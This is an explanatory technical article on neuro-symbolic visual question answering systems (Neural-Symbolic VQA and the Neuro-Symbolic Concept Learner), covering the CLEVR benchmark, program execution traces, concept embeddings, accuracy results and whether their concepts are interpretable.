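# Neuro-symbolic concept learners for visual question answering: does separating perception from reasoning make their concepts interpretable?

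## What do these systems do, and what would make their concepts interpretable?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. In a neuro-symbolic VQA system, neural networks, which learn from examples, describe the objects in the image and translate the question into a short program. Ordinary code then runs the program on the description. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) and *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) present two such systems. Both papers claim that a person can follow the reasoning, and the 2019 paper adds that a person can also inspect the learned concepts, such as "red" or "left of". Whether these claims are right depends a good deal on what "interpretable" means.

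### The task, and a small world for testing it

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task, using questions that people had written about photographs and clip-art scenes, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", "What is the mustache made of?" and "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" Their dataset had about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Ten people answered each question, and a system got full marks if its answer matched those of at least three of them.

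Scoring of this kind doesn't show how a system reached its answer, and questions about photographs can often be answered by guessing. People tend to ask what covers the ground when the answer is snow, so a system can learn to say "snow" without recognising any. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) uses this example and compares such systems to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

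CLEVR is a set of 100,000 computer-rendered images with about a million automatically generated questions. Each scene contains three to ten objects. Every object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, is large or small, is made of shiny metal or matte rubber, and has one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds of object. Objects also stand in four spatial relations (left, right, in front, behind). CLEVR defines these geometrically because their everyday meanings shift with viewpoint and context. The direction "behind" is the camera's line of sight projected onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction, so "behind" is definitely true or false for every pair of objects.

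One scene from the paper's appendix has only three objects. A small brown cube stands at the front, a gray cylinder behind it, and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", and answering it takes several steps:

```
scene                   → small cube, cylinder, large cube
filter_shape(cylinder)  → cylinder
relate(behind)          → large cube
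filter_shape(cube)      → large cube
query_color             → brown
```

The left-hand column is a program, and the whole record, with the intermediate results, is an execution trace. CLEVR's questions start as programs. The designers wrote 90 question families, each with one program template and, on average, four wordings. The software fills in the blanks ("cylinder", "behind"), runs the program on the true description of the scene to get the answer, and then produces the English sentence. It rejects questions that are ambiguous for that scene, and questions in which part of the description isn't needed to find the answer.

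CLEVR is useful for studying interpretability because researchers know every object's properties, the correct program and the correct result of each step. They can therefore check whether a system's "cylinder" picked out the cylinder, whereas with a photograph they can usually check little beyond the answer. They can also replace a system's vision with the true scene description, which Johnson and colleagues called "perfect sight", to separate mistakes in seeing from mistakes in reasoning.

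The three-object scene also shows why a correct answer proves little. Both cubes are brown, so a system that ignores the cylinder and answers "What color is the cube?" will also get "brown." The CLEVR designers called this shorter version the effective question. They computed it for the questions in their test by pruning steps from each program for as long as the answer stayed the same, and many long questions turned out to have short effective questions. When they tested the VQA systems of the day on questions about an object's attributes, accuracy had no clear relation to the length of the full program, but it fell as the effective question grew longer.

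CLEVR's designers acknowledged that some bias remains in its questions. They also warned that accuracy on CLEVR is not a goal in itself, because a system with hand-written knowledge of CLEVR's world could score well on it and fail everywhere else. This warning partly applies to the neuro-symbolic systems, because their programmers did write some of that knowledge into them, most importantly the list of operations that a program may use. A recent survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), still classes CLEVR as a diagnostic test of compositional reasoning, as its designers intended.

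### Three designs

The usual VQA system of the mid-2010s was a single network trained end to end. One part encoded the image as numbers, another encoded the question, and a classifier used both to pick an answer from a fixed list. None of the values computed between input and output had a name that a person could check. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) reports the accuracy of several such networks on the CLEVR benchmark. A basic version scored 54.3%, and the best, which could give more weight to some regions of the image than to others, scored 73.2%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 92.6%, and a network given only the question scored 47.0%.

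End-to-end networks soon caught up. By 2018 one of them, MAC, scored 98.9% in a comparison published by Yi and colleagues, whose own system scored 99.8%. Besides accuracy, the case for a neuro-symbolic design on CLEVR has therefore always depended on its needing fewer training examples and, more relevant here, on its being open to inspection.

A different approach is to assemble a new network for each question. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) does this by connecting small trainable modules according to the question's grammar. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two "attend" modules produce heat maps, one of red shapes and one of circles. A "re-attend[above]" module shifts the circle map upward, a "combine" module intersects the two maps, and a "measure" module uses the result to answer yes or no. Andreas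 and colleagues called this process "crucially not logical", despite its resemblance to logic, because the modules exchange continuous maps and nothing becomes discrete until the final answer.

Two years later Johnson and colleagues made the translation from question to program learnable as well, and gave the modules one generic architecture. Their model scored 96.9% on CLEVR when trained on all 700,000 of the dataset's correct programs, and 95.4% when trained on 18,000. Its programs are easy to read, but a name like "filter_color[red]" only identifies a module. It doesn't guarantee that the module finds red things, because the modules learn only from whether the final answer was right.

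The design with a scene parser and an executor keeps the logic out of the trained part. In the system of Yi and colleagues, the scene parser is a set of neural networks that turns the image into a list of objects, each with a shape, size, colour, material and position. The executor is a collection of Python functions that filter, relate and count the entries in that list. Mao and colleagues kept this division but dropped the labelled objects from which the earlier parser had learned its categories. Their system describes each object by a list of numbers and learns from questions and answers which numbers go with which word. Both systems still learn the meaning of "cube" through training, although programmers fixed the meaning of "count" in code.

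### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A list of numbers that stands for something is an embedding, or vector. With two numbers, one can draw it as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Training places the arrows so that things which ought to count as alike point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how far they do. One multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

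cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect the result.

As a toy example, suppose the concept "red" has the embedding (1, 0), "orange" has (0.6, 0.8), and an object in the image has the colour vector (1.6, 1.2), which has length 2. The object's similarity to "red" is 1.6 / 2 = 0.80, and its similarity to "orange" is (0.96 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.96, so the system would more readily classify it as orange than red. Relations work in much the same way, but with a vector for a pair of objects instead of a single object.

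Real embeddings have many more entries, and individual entries generally have no meaning that a person could state. The name ORANGE only marks where a vector is stored, and when a program calls for orange objects, the code fetches whatever vector training has left there. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, define the concept "orange" as a symbol that picks out the set of orange objects, which fairly describes the vector's purpose. To find out whether a particular trained vector does this, one has to measure which objects end up near it.

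### What "interpretable" can mean

Calling a system "interpretable" can mean at least three things. The first is that a person can follow the program and intermediate results it produces. The second is that each concept means what its name says, so that "cube" picks out cubes, even in scenes unlike the ones in training. The third is faithfulness, which means that the explanation describes the computation that actually gave the answer. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others more easily than one might expect.

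Take the scene with two brown cubes and a gray cylinder again, and ask how many cubes there are.

```
filter_shape(cube)  → small brown object, large brown object
count               → 2
```

Anyone can read these two lines, and the answer is right. But suppose that in all the training scenes the cubes were brown and nothing else was, and that the system's "cube" concept actually detects brown. The trace would be identical, yet if the cylinder were painted brown, the count would rise to 3. The trace can therefore be readable even when "cube" is the wrong label for what the system detects.

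This has happened outside toy examples. Yi and colleagues trained their system on a variant of CLEVR in which cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four. They found that the scene parser had learned to tell shape by colour, while the executor still worked as programmed.

The brown-detector's trace is still faithful in a limited way, because the code did keep the objects labelled "cube" and count them. Conversely, a trace can be unfaithful even when its names are accurate, as the early module networks show. Andreas and colleagues combined the output of their modules with the prediction of a separate network that read only the question, because "brown" is a reasonable guess for the colour of a bear when the image is poor. As a result, "attend[bear]" may find the bear and "classify[color]" may judge its colour properly, but the answer "brown" may still depend more on the wording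 of the question than on anything in the picture, which a diagram of the modules would not show.

One module can also end up performing another's function. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) studied a network that judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the two numbers. The network correctly answered "false", but its "find[dogs]" module had failed to mark one of the dogs, because a single module was doing both the finding and the filtering. The researchers had supplied the correct program, so misreading the sentence cannot explain the missed dog. They use "module-wise faithfulness" to mean that each module's output is what a person would expect from its name. The term combines what a concept means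 with how the network reached its answer, which are better kept separate here.

A fixed executor does rule out one kind of failure, because a Python function that counts cannot start filtering instead during training. *ViperGPT* (2023) describes a later system that generates Python code and uses large pretrained models for perception, and claims that this "guarantees faithfulness by construction". That seems right for the logical steps, but the guarantee doesn't cover what happens inside the visual models, which is where a "cube" concept that tracks brown would be.

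The claims made for the two main systems differ slightly. In 2018 Yi and colleagues wrote that symbolic execution "offers full transparency to the reasoning process", and proposed that an interpretable model should output the correct program as well as the correct answer. This is a demanding test of whether a system has understood the question, but a system could pass it even if its concept "cube" meant brown.

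Mao and colleagues went further in 2019, writing that their reasoning model "enjoys full interpretability" and that it learns "fully interpretable visual concepts". When asked about a big box to the left of a blue metal cylinder, the system stopped at the first step because it couldn't find the cylinder. They read out its description of the object and found that it had misjudged the material. On a question about a photograph, the system answered correctly, but the trace showed that it had located a dish instead of a cake. An end-to-end network would have given them no comparable trace to inspect. In both cases, though, a person had to see the picture to notice that the label was wrong. In 2025 Mao and colleagues were still writing that the modular design "enables interpretable, robust, and accurate visual reasoning". The later claims extend the 2018 claim about reasoning to the concepts,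 which the system learns in training rather than getting from a programmer.

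## How does Neural-Symbolic VQA separate seeing from reasoning?

Neural-Symbolic VQA (Yi et al., 2018) processes the image and the question in separate networks. The scene parser produces a table of objects from the image alone, and the question parser produces a program from the question alone. Only the executor combines the two, by running the program on the table. Because the table doesn't depend on the question, a mistake in how it describes a cube will be there for every question about that image.

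In Yi's *Neural-Symbolic Visual Question Answering (NS-VQA)*, the code that accompanies the paper, the user runs the networks one after another, and each writes its output to a file. Before the reasoning starts, the objects in all the validation images are already listed in a 15 MB file that anyone can open. The paper reports that each image needs under 100 bytes of storage, compared with at least 20,000 for a system that keeps the image or its feature maps. But the executor cannot recover anything that the file leaves out.

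### The scene parser

The scene parser has two networks. The first, Mask R-CNN, is a standard object detector that outlines each object and assigns it a class and a confidence score. The system drops any object scoring below 0.9. There are 48 classes, one for each combination of three shapes, two materials and eight colours, such as "blue rubber cube".

The second network is a ResNet-34, an image-recognition network with 34 layers. It receives the cut-out object and the whole image, and estimates the object's position in three dimensions. The whole image is necessary because, in a cut-out, a small cube near the camera can look much like a large one further away. The paper's main text lists size among the detector's outputs, but the 48 detector classes in the appendix don't include it, so presumably the second network estimates size too.

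CLEVR's images come with a list of objects but without their outlines. Yi and colleagues therefore rendered 4,000 new images with CLEVR's software, which also provided the outline, shape, size, material, colour and coordinates of every object. They trained the detector on these images, ran it on the same images, matched each detected segment to the true object it overlapped, and trained the second network on the matched pairs. Neither network ever received a question or an answer.

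### From question to program

The question parser is a sequence-to-sequence network, a type of model that was then common in machine translation. Its encoder processes the question in both directions and produces a vector e_i for each word. Its decoder then generates the program one operation at a time. Before choosing operation t, the decoder compares its current state, a vector q_t, with every word's vector and turns the results into weights:

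α_ti = exp(q_t · e_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t · e_j)

If a question had only two words and their products with q_t were 2 and 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The decoder multiplies each word vector by its weight and adds the results, and a final layer uses this sum and q_t to give each possible operation a probability. The network also has to handle the synonyms that Johnson and colleagues built into CLEVR's questions. For example, it has to translate "ball" into `filter_shape[sphere]`.

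Yi and colleagues trained this network in two stages. They started with a small number of questions paired with their correct programs. The best-known version used 270, three from each of CLEVR's 90 question families. They then continued without correct programs, using a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE. The parser generates a program, the executor runs it, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Programs whose reward exceeds a baseline become more probable.

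Reinforcement learning was necessary because a Python function such as `count` provides no gradient, which is used to work out how to change a network's weights to improve the result. Training on answers changes only the question parser, so the scene parser keeps the weights it learned from labelled images.

### A program run by hand

In the slides for their conference talk, Yi and colleagues work through a scene with five objects. The scene parser produces this table:

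| ID | Shape | Size | Colour | Material | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | small | purple | metal | −0.45 | −1.10 | 0.35 |
| 2 | cube | large | green | metal | 3.83 | −0.04 | 0.70 |
| 3 | cube | large | green | metal | −3.20 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 4 | cylinder | small | purple | rubber | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.35 |
| 5 | cube | large | green | metal | 1.58 | −1.60 | 0.70 |

The question is "How many cubes that are behind the cylinder are large?" The executor has one Python function, or module, for each operation in the program, and passes the output of each module to the next. The slides leave out `scene` and `unique`, but with those two modules restored the run looks like this:

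```
scene                   → [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]   list of objects
filter_shape[cylinder]  → [4]               list of objects
unique                  → 4                 single object
relate_behind           → [1, 2, 3, 5]      list of objects
filter_shape[cube]      → [1, 2, 3, 5]      list of objects
filter_size[large]      → [2, 3, 5]         list of objects
count                   → 3                 number
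```

The first filter keeps the rows whose shape is "cylinder". `unique` takes the one remaining object out of its list, because `relate_behind` needs a single object to measure from. The cylinder's y coordinate is 1.31 and the other four objects have lower ones, which in this table apparently means they are further from the camera, so `relate_behind` returns all four. They are all cubes, so the next filter removes nothing. The size filter removes object 1, which leaves three objects to count.

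This answer depends only on the table and the program. If the scene parser had labelled object 5 as small, the last list would have been [2, 3] and the answer 2, and anyone could have found the wrong entry quickly by checking the table against the picture. As in the earlier scene with two brown cubes, though, a shorter program would give the same answer, because counting all the large objects also gives 3.

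Some questions need two lines of reasoning. To answer "Is the purple thing the same shape as the large gray rubber thing?", a program in the paper's appendix first finds the gray object and looks up its shape, which is a cube. It then starts again with a second `scene`, finds the purple object and looks up its shape, which is a sphere. The module `equal_shape` compares the two shapes and returns "no".

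### When the modules do not fit together

Every module accepts certain types of input and returns a certain type of output. `count` takes a list and returns a number, for instance, while `query_color` takes a single object and returns a colour. The question parser can propose modules in any order, including orders that make no sense. Suppose that someone asks about the colour of the cylinder in the table above, and the parser leaves out `unique`:

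```
scene                   → [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
filter_shape[cylinder]  → [4]
query_color             → error
```

The list contains only the right object, but `query_color` can't take a list as input. When this happens, the executor raises an error flag, and the system picks at random from the answers the last module could have given. With eight colours, it picks the correct answer, "purple", one time in eight. If the last module returns yes or no, the random answer is right half the time.

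When the random draw happens to give the correct answer, "purple", the first two steps are also correct, but they didn't produce the answer. The trace explains the answer faithfully only if it includes the error and the random draw. Showing only the modules and the final answer would hide both. An accuracy figure can also include some of these lucky guesses.

Guessing is reasonable on a benchmark, where a blank scores no better than a wrong answer, but stopping would make more sense for a system promoted for its transparency. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes a CLEVR system that handles a related failure more strictly. Like Neural-Symbolic VQA, it turns detected objects into symbolic facts, but it reasons over them with answer-set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions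 that satisfy every rule. Its `unique` step must pass on exactly one object. If two objects reach that step, a constraint rules out that set of conclusions, so the program cannot choose one arbitrarily and continue.

### Accuracy on CLEVR

Yi and colleagues reported these accuracies on CLEVR's validation set in 2018, in per cent and averaged over three runs:

| Annotated programs | Count | Exist | Compare number | Compare attribute | Query attribute | Overall |
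|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 64.5 | 87.4 | 53.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 74.4 |
| 180 | 85.0 | 92.9 | 83.4 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 89.5 |
| 270 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The rows differ only in the first stage of the question parser's training, so vision can't explain the 25-point gap between 90 and 270 programs. With 90 programs, the system was barely better than chance at comparing numbers. Reinforcement can only strengthen programs that the parser already sometimes proposes, and one example per question family was probably too few for reinforcement to start working.

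The system learned from far more than the 270 programs, because its second training stage used every question and answer in CLEVR's training set, about 700,000 pairs. It still needed fewer pairs than its rivals. According to the slides, it reached 99.7% accuracy with a tenth of the questions and 91% with a hundredth, 44 points ahead of the strongest competitor.

The survey *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) takes the 99.8% accuracy as evidence that symbolic structure helps when the images are clean and the set of possible programs is well defined. CLEVR meets both conditions by design. On CLEVR-Humans, which pairs the same images with questions that people wrote, Yi and colleagues reached only 67.8% with 500 annotated CLEVR programs, and 67.0% with 18,000. Since the images are the same, the drop in accuracy must come from turning people's wording into programs, or from questions that the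 available operations cannot express.

### Where the errors come from when the scenes change

Yi and colleagues also tried the design on 10,000 scenes from the video game Minecraft, each with three to six objects drawn from 12 kinds. The table now had columns for an object's kind, its position on the ground and the direction it faced. The questions used nested categories, so a wolf also counted as an animal. For "What direction is the closest creature facing?", the program filters for creatures, keeps the closest, and looks up its direction.

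They trained the system on 9,000 of the images and tested it on the other 1,000. Accuracy was 71.1% with 50 annotated programs, 72.4% with 100, 86.9% with 200 and 87.3% with 500. They found that most wrong answers came from objects heavily hidden behind others, while the question parser continued to work well. The levelling-off after 200 programs fits this explanation, since more language training cannot help the system detect hidden objects.

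In an informal test on photographs of CLEVR-like objects made from paper boxes and rolls, the scene parser described most of the objects correctly without further training, but it sometimes listed a shadow as an object. The executor would count that shadow like any other row in the table.

In a more recent test, Dong, Das and Sifa (2025) made better use of the separation by replacing only the object detector. In *Bridging Language and Scenes through Explicit 3-D Model Construction*, they gave Neural-Symbolic VQA a newer detector, which raised its accuracy on CLEVR to 99.93%. Accuracy fell to 98.39% on 4,000 images they rendered from four different camera positions, and to 97.90% and 97.60% on two sets of images with objects crowded together. In one scene with two gray cubes close to each other, the system misplaced the small one and so miscounted the objects in front of a yellow cylinder.

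Dong and colleagues replaced the network that estimates positions with a procedure that builds a 3-D model of the scene and adjusts it until its projection matches the image. They kept the detector, the question parser and the executor. Accuracy rose to 99.80% on the new camera positions, and to 99.30% and 99.00% on the crowded scenes. They were promoting their own method, and they designed the crowded scenes after noticing that the older system struggled with them. But they changed only one part, so the improvement is good evidence that wrong positions caused most of the errors. A network trained end to end would have had no separate position estimates to replace.

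The table can also cause errors, because it keeps only the scene parser's best guess. Suppose a question asks for the colour of the large car, and the scene parser gives one car a 10% chance of being large and another a 45% chance. The table will list both as small, so the filter for large objects will return an empty list. `unique` will then have nothing to return, even though the second car is clearly the better candidate.

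In *Super-CLEVR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a version of the system that keeps these probabilities and multiplies them over the steps of the program. Their scenes contain 21 vehicle models instead of simple solids, and parts of a vehicle can differ in colour and material from the rest of the vehicle. The original system scored 92.80% on these scenes, and the version with probabilities scored 95.76%. Question parsing was over 99% accurate even with a simple network, so the remaining difficulty was largely visual. When they trained the original system on plain vehicles and tested it on vehicles with textures and differing parts, its accuracy dropped from 95.19% to 73.11%, although the questions and scene layouts were the same.

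### Where the names get their meaning

The object table contains ordinary words such as "cube" and "metal", and on CLEVR's images they are nearly always right. This is because Yi and colleagues trained the scene parser to reproduce the shape and material that CLEVR's rendering software records for every object it draws, not because the system separates reasoning from perception. If they had swapped "cube" and "sphere" in the labels of all 4,000 training images, the architecture would have been the same and the traces just as easy to read, but the table would have listed every cube as a sphere.

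The programs get their vocabulary in a similar way, from people who decided beforehand what words like "cube" would stand for. `filter_shape[cube]` looks for "cube" in the shape column, so the word in the program has to match the word in the table. The question parser learned when to use the word from annotated programs, and the scene parser learned which objects to apply it to from labelled images.

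The Minecraft questions show how much depends on such decisions. Their designers classed trees as creatures, so `filter_creature` is working correctly when it keeps a tree, even though someone who reads "creature" in its everyday sense would report a bug.

Even full labelling did not rule out the parser's confusion of shape with colour, because labels specify which objects are cubes but not which visible property the network should use to recognise them.

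Full labels were easy to get for CLEVR because the software that drew the scenes already had all the facts about them. For photographs, people would have to choose which attributes to record, then outline and describe the objects by hand. Mao and colleagues granted that the 2018 system performs well, but objected that it "requires fully-annotated scenes during training". It was the only one of the seven systems in their comparison that needed attribute labels.

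## How does the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner learn concepts from answers?

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL) learns without those labels. Each training example has an image, a question such as "What is the shape of the red object?" and the answer, "cube". Nobody marks which object is red or which is the cube, so the system has to work out what red things and cubes look like from many thousands of examples.

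Mao and colleagues replaced the 2018 system's table of words. An entry in that table was either "cube" or "sphere", with nothing in between, so training could not use a wrong answer to improve the entry slightly. In NS-CL, every judgement about an object is a probability between 0 and 1, and the executor calculates with these probabilities, which is called quasi-symbolic execution. The answer then depends smoothly on how the system classifies each object, so training can pass an error in the answer back to the vision networks.

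### From features to a probability

Like the 2018 system, NS-CL uses Mask R-CNN, but only to draw a box around each object. A ResNet-34 network then produces two lists of numbers per object, one for the region inside the box and one for the whole image, and the system joins them end to end. The later steps use only this joined list, called o_i for object i. Including the whole image helps with size and position, as in the 2018 system, but it also adds information about an object's neighbours to its features, so the architecture allows a concept like "red" to depend partly on nearby objects.

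The next step is an attribute operator, a small neural network that maps the features into the vector space of one attribute. Colour, shape, material and size have one operator each, so every object gets a colour vector, a shape vector and so on. The system compares the relevant one with the concept embedding by cosine similarity. For "cube", the probability is

Pr[object i is a cube] = σ( (cos(u_shape(o_i), v_cube) − γ) / τ )

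where u_shape is the shape operator and v_cube is the embedding of "cube". The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and gives 0.5 when x is 0. The constant γ is therefore the similarity at which the system is undecided, and τ sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. With the illustrative values γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.27, and a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.73. (In the main text of the paper the division by τ stands outside the sigmoid, which would allow "probabilities" of up to 10. The appendix has it in the right place.)

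The system calculates each of these probabilities separately, so they can add up to more than 1. For example, an object can be brown with probability 0.95 and gray with probability 0.12.

### How the system can tell that red is a colour

Where the 2018 system had `filter_shape[cube]`, NS-CL has just `Filter(cube)`, which doesn't specify an attribute. The system therefore needs to know that it should compare "cube" with shape vectors and "red" with colour vectors. For this purpose each concept has a second vector, b, with one weight for each attribute. The weights add up to 1, and the full formula uses all of them:

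Pr[object i is red] = σ( Σ_a b_a^red · (cos(u_a(o_i), v_red) − γ) / τ )

The sum runs over the attributes a. If b gives colour a weight of 1, the other attributes drop out, and the formula has the same form as the one for "cube". Suppose instead that b gives colour 0.9 and shape 0.1, so that whether an object counts as "red" depends partly on its shape. If the object's similarity to "red" is 0.8 in the colour space and 0.2 in the shape space, then with the same constants as before, the sum is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−3) = 2.4, and the probability is 0.92 instead of 0.95.

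The published descriptions leave open whether training sets these weights or the programmers filled them in. Mao and colleagues list the ResNet-34, the attribute operators and the concept embeddings as the parts of the vision module that training adjusts, but not b. The project page at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes the embeddings as "jointly trained" and doesn't mention b either. The formula is some evidence that b is learned, since a hand-written assignment would need only ones and zeros. Questions could also teach it in principle, because "What color is the cube?" with the answer "red" is evidence that red is a colour. The system discovered from answers that red and green belong together only if b is learned.

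### Relations and "the same colour"

For a relation, the system joins the features of two objects and treats the pair as it would treat a single object. Mao and colleagues describe this calculation in words. Written like the others, it is

Pr[object i is left of object j] = σ( (cos(u_rel(o_i, o_j), v_left) − γ) / τ )

A scene with three objects gives a grid of nine such probabilities for "left". CLEVR defines "left" by geometry, but NS-CL contains no such definition and has to learn from answers which features of a pair of objects go with the word.

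CLEVR also has questions about whether two objects share an attribute. Here the system compares the two objects directly:

Pr[objects i and j have the same colour] = σ( (cos(u_color(o_i), u_color(o_j)) − γ) / τ )

This formula contains no concept embedding, so NS-CL can detect that two objects have the same colour without identifying the colour. A correct answer to "Are they the same colour?" is therefore no evidence that the embedding of "red" is right.

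### Running a program on probabilities

The language for CLEVR has 13 operations. Most of them take a set of objects as input. The executor represents this set by giving each object a probability of belonging to it. In the table, in_i is object i's probability before the operation.

| Operation | What the executor calculates |
|---|---|
| Scene | 1 for every object |
| Filter(concept) | for each object, the smaller of in_i and the probability of the concept |
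| Relate(relation) | for each object i, the sum over all j of in_j × Pr[i stands in the relation to j] |
| Intersection, Union | for each object, the smaller or the larger of two inputs |
| Query(attribute) | a probability for each concept of that attribute |
| Exist | the largest in_i |
| Count | the sum of all in_i |

Two more operations use the "same attribute" formula. One finds all objects that match a given object, and the other compares two objects. The last three operations compare counts.

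Unique isn't in the list because the executor applies it automatically whenever an operation needs a single object. Unique converts each object's probability p into its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and then applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raising e to the power of a logit gives the odds, p / (1 − p), so Unique divides each object's odds by the sum of all the objects' odds.

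The three-object scene with the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" shows how this works. The program is

```
Query(color, Filter(cube, Relate(behind, Filter(cylinder, Scene))))
```

and the executor works from the inside outwards. Suppose that the gray cylinder has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to "cylinder", the large brown cube 0.4 and the small brown cube 0.1. With γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the sigmoid turns these into 0.95, 0.27 and 0.02. Suppose also that the system gives a probability of 0.98 to "behind" for every pair where it is true and 0.02 everywhere else, and that the probabilities of "cube" are 0.05 for the cylinder, 0.88 for the large cube and 0.98 for the small one.

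| Step | Gray cylinder | Large brown cube | Small brown cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter(cylinder) | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Unique | 0.981 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Relate(behind) | 0.021 | 0.963 | 0.020 |
| Filter(cube) | 0.021 | 0.881 | 0.020 |
| Unique | 0.003 | 0.994 | 0.003 |

The first Unique almost rules out the large cube as the cylinder. A probability of 0.95 means odds of about 20 to 1, while 0.27 means odds of 0.37 to 1, so the cylinder gets 98% of the total. Relate then multiplies each object's share by its row in the grid for "behind" and adds up the results. For the large cube this is 0.981 × 0.98 + 0.018 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.963. The filter for cubes keeps the smaller of 0.963 and 0.881.

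The last step, Query, determines the colour. Suppose both cubes are brown with probability 0.95 and gray with probability 0.12, the cylinder is gray with probability 0.95 and brown with probability 0.02, and the other six colours have probabilities close to zero. These probabilities don't add up to 1, so Query first divides each by the object's total, which gives the large cube 0.888 for brown and 0.112 for gray. It then averages the results over the objects, using the last row of the table as weights. This gives 0.885 for brown and 0.115 for gray, so the system answers "brown".

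In the 2018 system, `unique` had no object to return if the filter before it found nothing. The softened Unique always returns something, because its outputs add up to 1 whatever goes in. If the three objects had probabilities of only 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, Unique would turn them into 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and the program would continue with objects that the filter had nearly ruled out. The trained system avoids this with separate checks that stop the run when no object or more than one object fits the description.

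Because Filter takes the minimum, an object that passes three filters at 0.9 each keeps a score of 0.9. The score would be 0.73 if the executor multiplied the probabilities, as the probabilistic version of the 2018 system does in *Super-CLEVR*. Count adds the scores of all the objects, so small uncertainties accumulate. In the three-object scene, the number of cylinders is 0.95 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 1.24, which is still closest to the right answer, 1.

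Comparisons of counts use their own constants, which Mao and colleagues give as 0.5 and 0.25. If one set adds up to 2 and another to 3, the probability that the first has fewer objects is σ((3 − 2 − 1 + 0.5) / 0.25) = σ(2) = 0.88. If both add up to 3, it is 0.12. The model needs these probabilities mainly for training. Afterwards, one can replace them with yes-or-no values and run the program as Yi and colleagues did.

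### What the question parser knows about words

The question parser produces a tree of operations instead of a sequence. Before parsing, hand-written rules replace the words that stand for concepts with their type. In Mao and colleagues' example, "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?" in effect becomes "What is the attribute 1 of the object concept 1 relation 1 of the object concept 2?", with "red matte object" treated as one unit.

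A recurrent network encodes this simplified question as a vector. A decoder uses the vector to choose the outermost operation, Query, and gives it attribute 1. It then updates the vector and chooses the next operation inwards, Filter with object concept 1. It repeats this to choose Relate with relation 1, Filter with object concept 2, and finally Scene, which takes no input and ends the branch. For an operation with two inputs, such as Intersection, the decoder produces two updated vectors and continues separately from each.

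The parser's vector for a concept word depends only on the word's type. "Red" and "cube" are both object concepts, so the parser can tell them apart only by their position in the sentence. This lets it handle a colour word that never occurred in its training questions. When `Filter(cube)` appears in a trace, the parser has only copied "cube" from the question, so the program doesn't show what the system has learned about cubes. What it has learned is in the attribute operators and in the separate embedding that the executor looks up under the name "cube".

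### What one answer can teach

Training adjusts the vision side of the system to make the correct answer more probable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a model closely related to NS-CL in *A Competence-aware Curriculum for Visual Concepts Learning via Question Answering* and trained its concept embeddings to maximise the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The penalty is minus that logarithm, which in the example above would be 0.12 if the correct answer is brown and 2.16 if it is gray.

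Every step from the image features to the answer is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each part would affect the penalty. If the answer should have been "gray", the algorithm can change the colour operator so that the large cube's colour vector moves closer to the embedding of "gray", move that embedding, or change the image features. It can also reduce the probability that the program picked out the large cube. A single answer isn't enough to determine which of these caused the error, and training changes all of them a little.

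The model can separate the concepts because its training examples vary. If the embeddings are still random and the question "What is the shape of the red object?" has the answer "cube", training moves "red" towards the features of the cubes in that image, and "cube" towards the features of the objects the model currently classifies as red. When the red object in another image is a sphere, the association between "red" and cubes weakens. Over many images, only the colour stays the same whenever the model answers questions about "red" correctly. This works as long as the training images combine colours and shapes freely, as CLEVR's standard images do.

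Because Filter keeps only the smaller of two numbers, it also passes the gradient only to the smaller one. For the large cube in the worked example, "cube" gave 0.881 and "behind" gave 0.963. Almost all of the correction therefore goes to "cube", and the system learns very little about "behind" from the question. Mao and colleagues noticed that in CLEVR's own questions a Filter follows every Relate, and that this made relations harder to learn. The minimum may well be part of the reason, though they don't make that connection. To help the system learn relations, they introduced a new kind of question, such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?" For these questions, the executor adds up the output of Relate directly, so every entry for "left" affects the answer.

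The choice between programs has no gradient, so Mao and colleagues trained the question parser with REINFORCE, as Yi and colleagues had. Later in training, when the visual concepts are good enough to hold fixed, they replaced random sampling with an exhaustive search. The system lists all valid programs for a question, runs each one on its own description of the scene, and keeps those that answer correctly. The parser then trains on these programs. Some of them are right only by luck in that scene, so training weights each program by the probability the parser already assigns to it.

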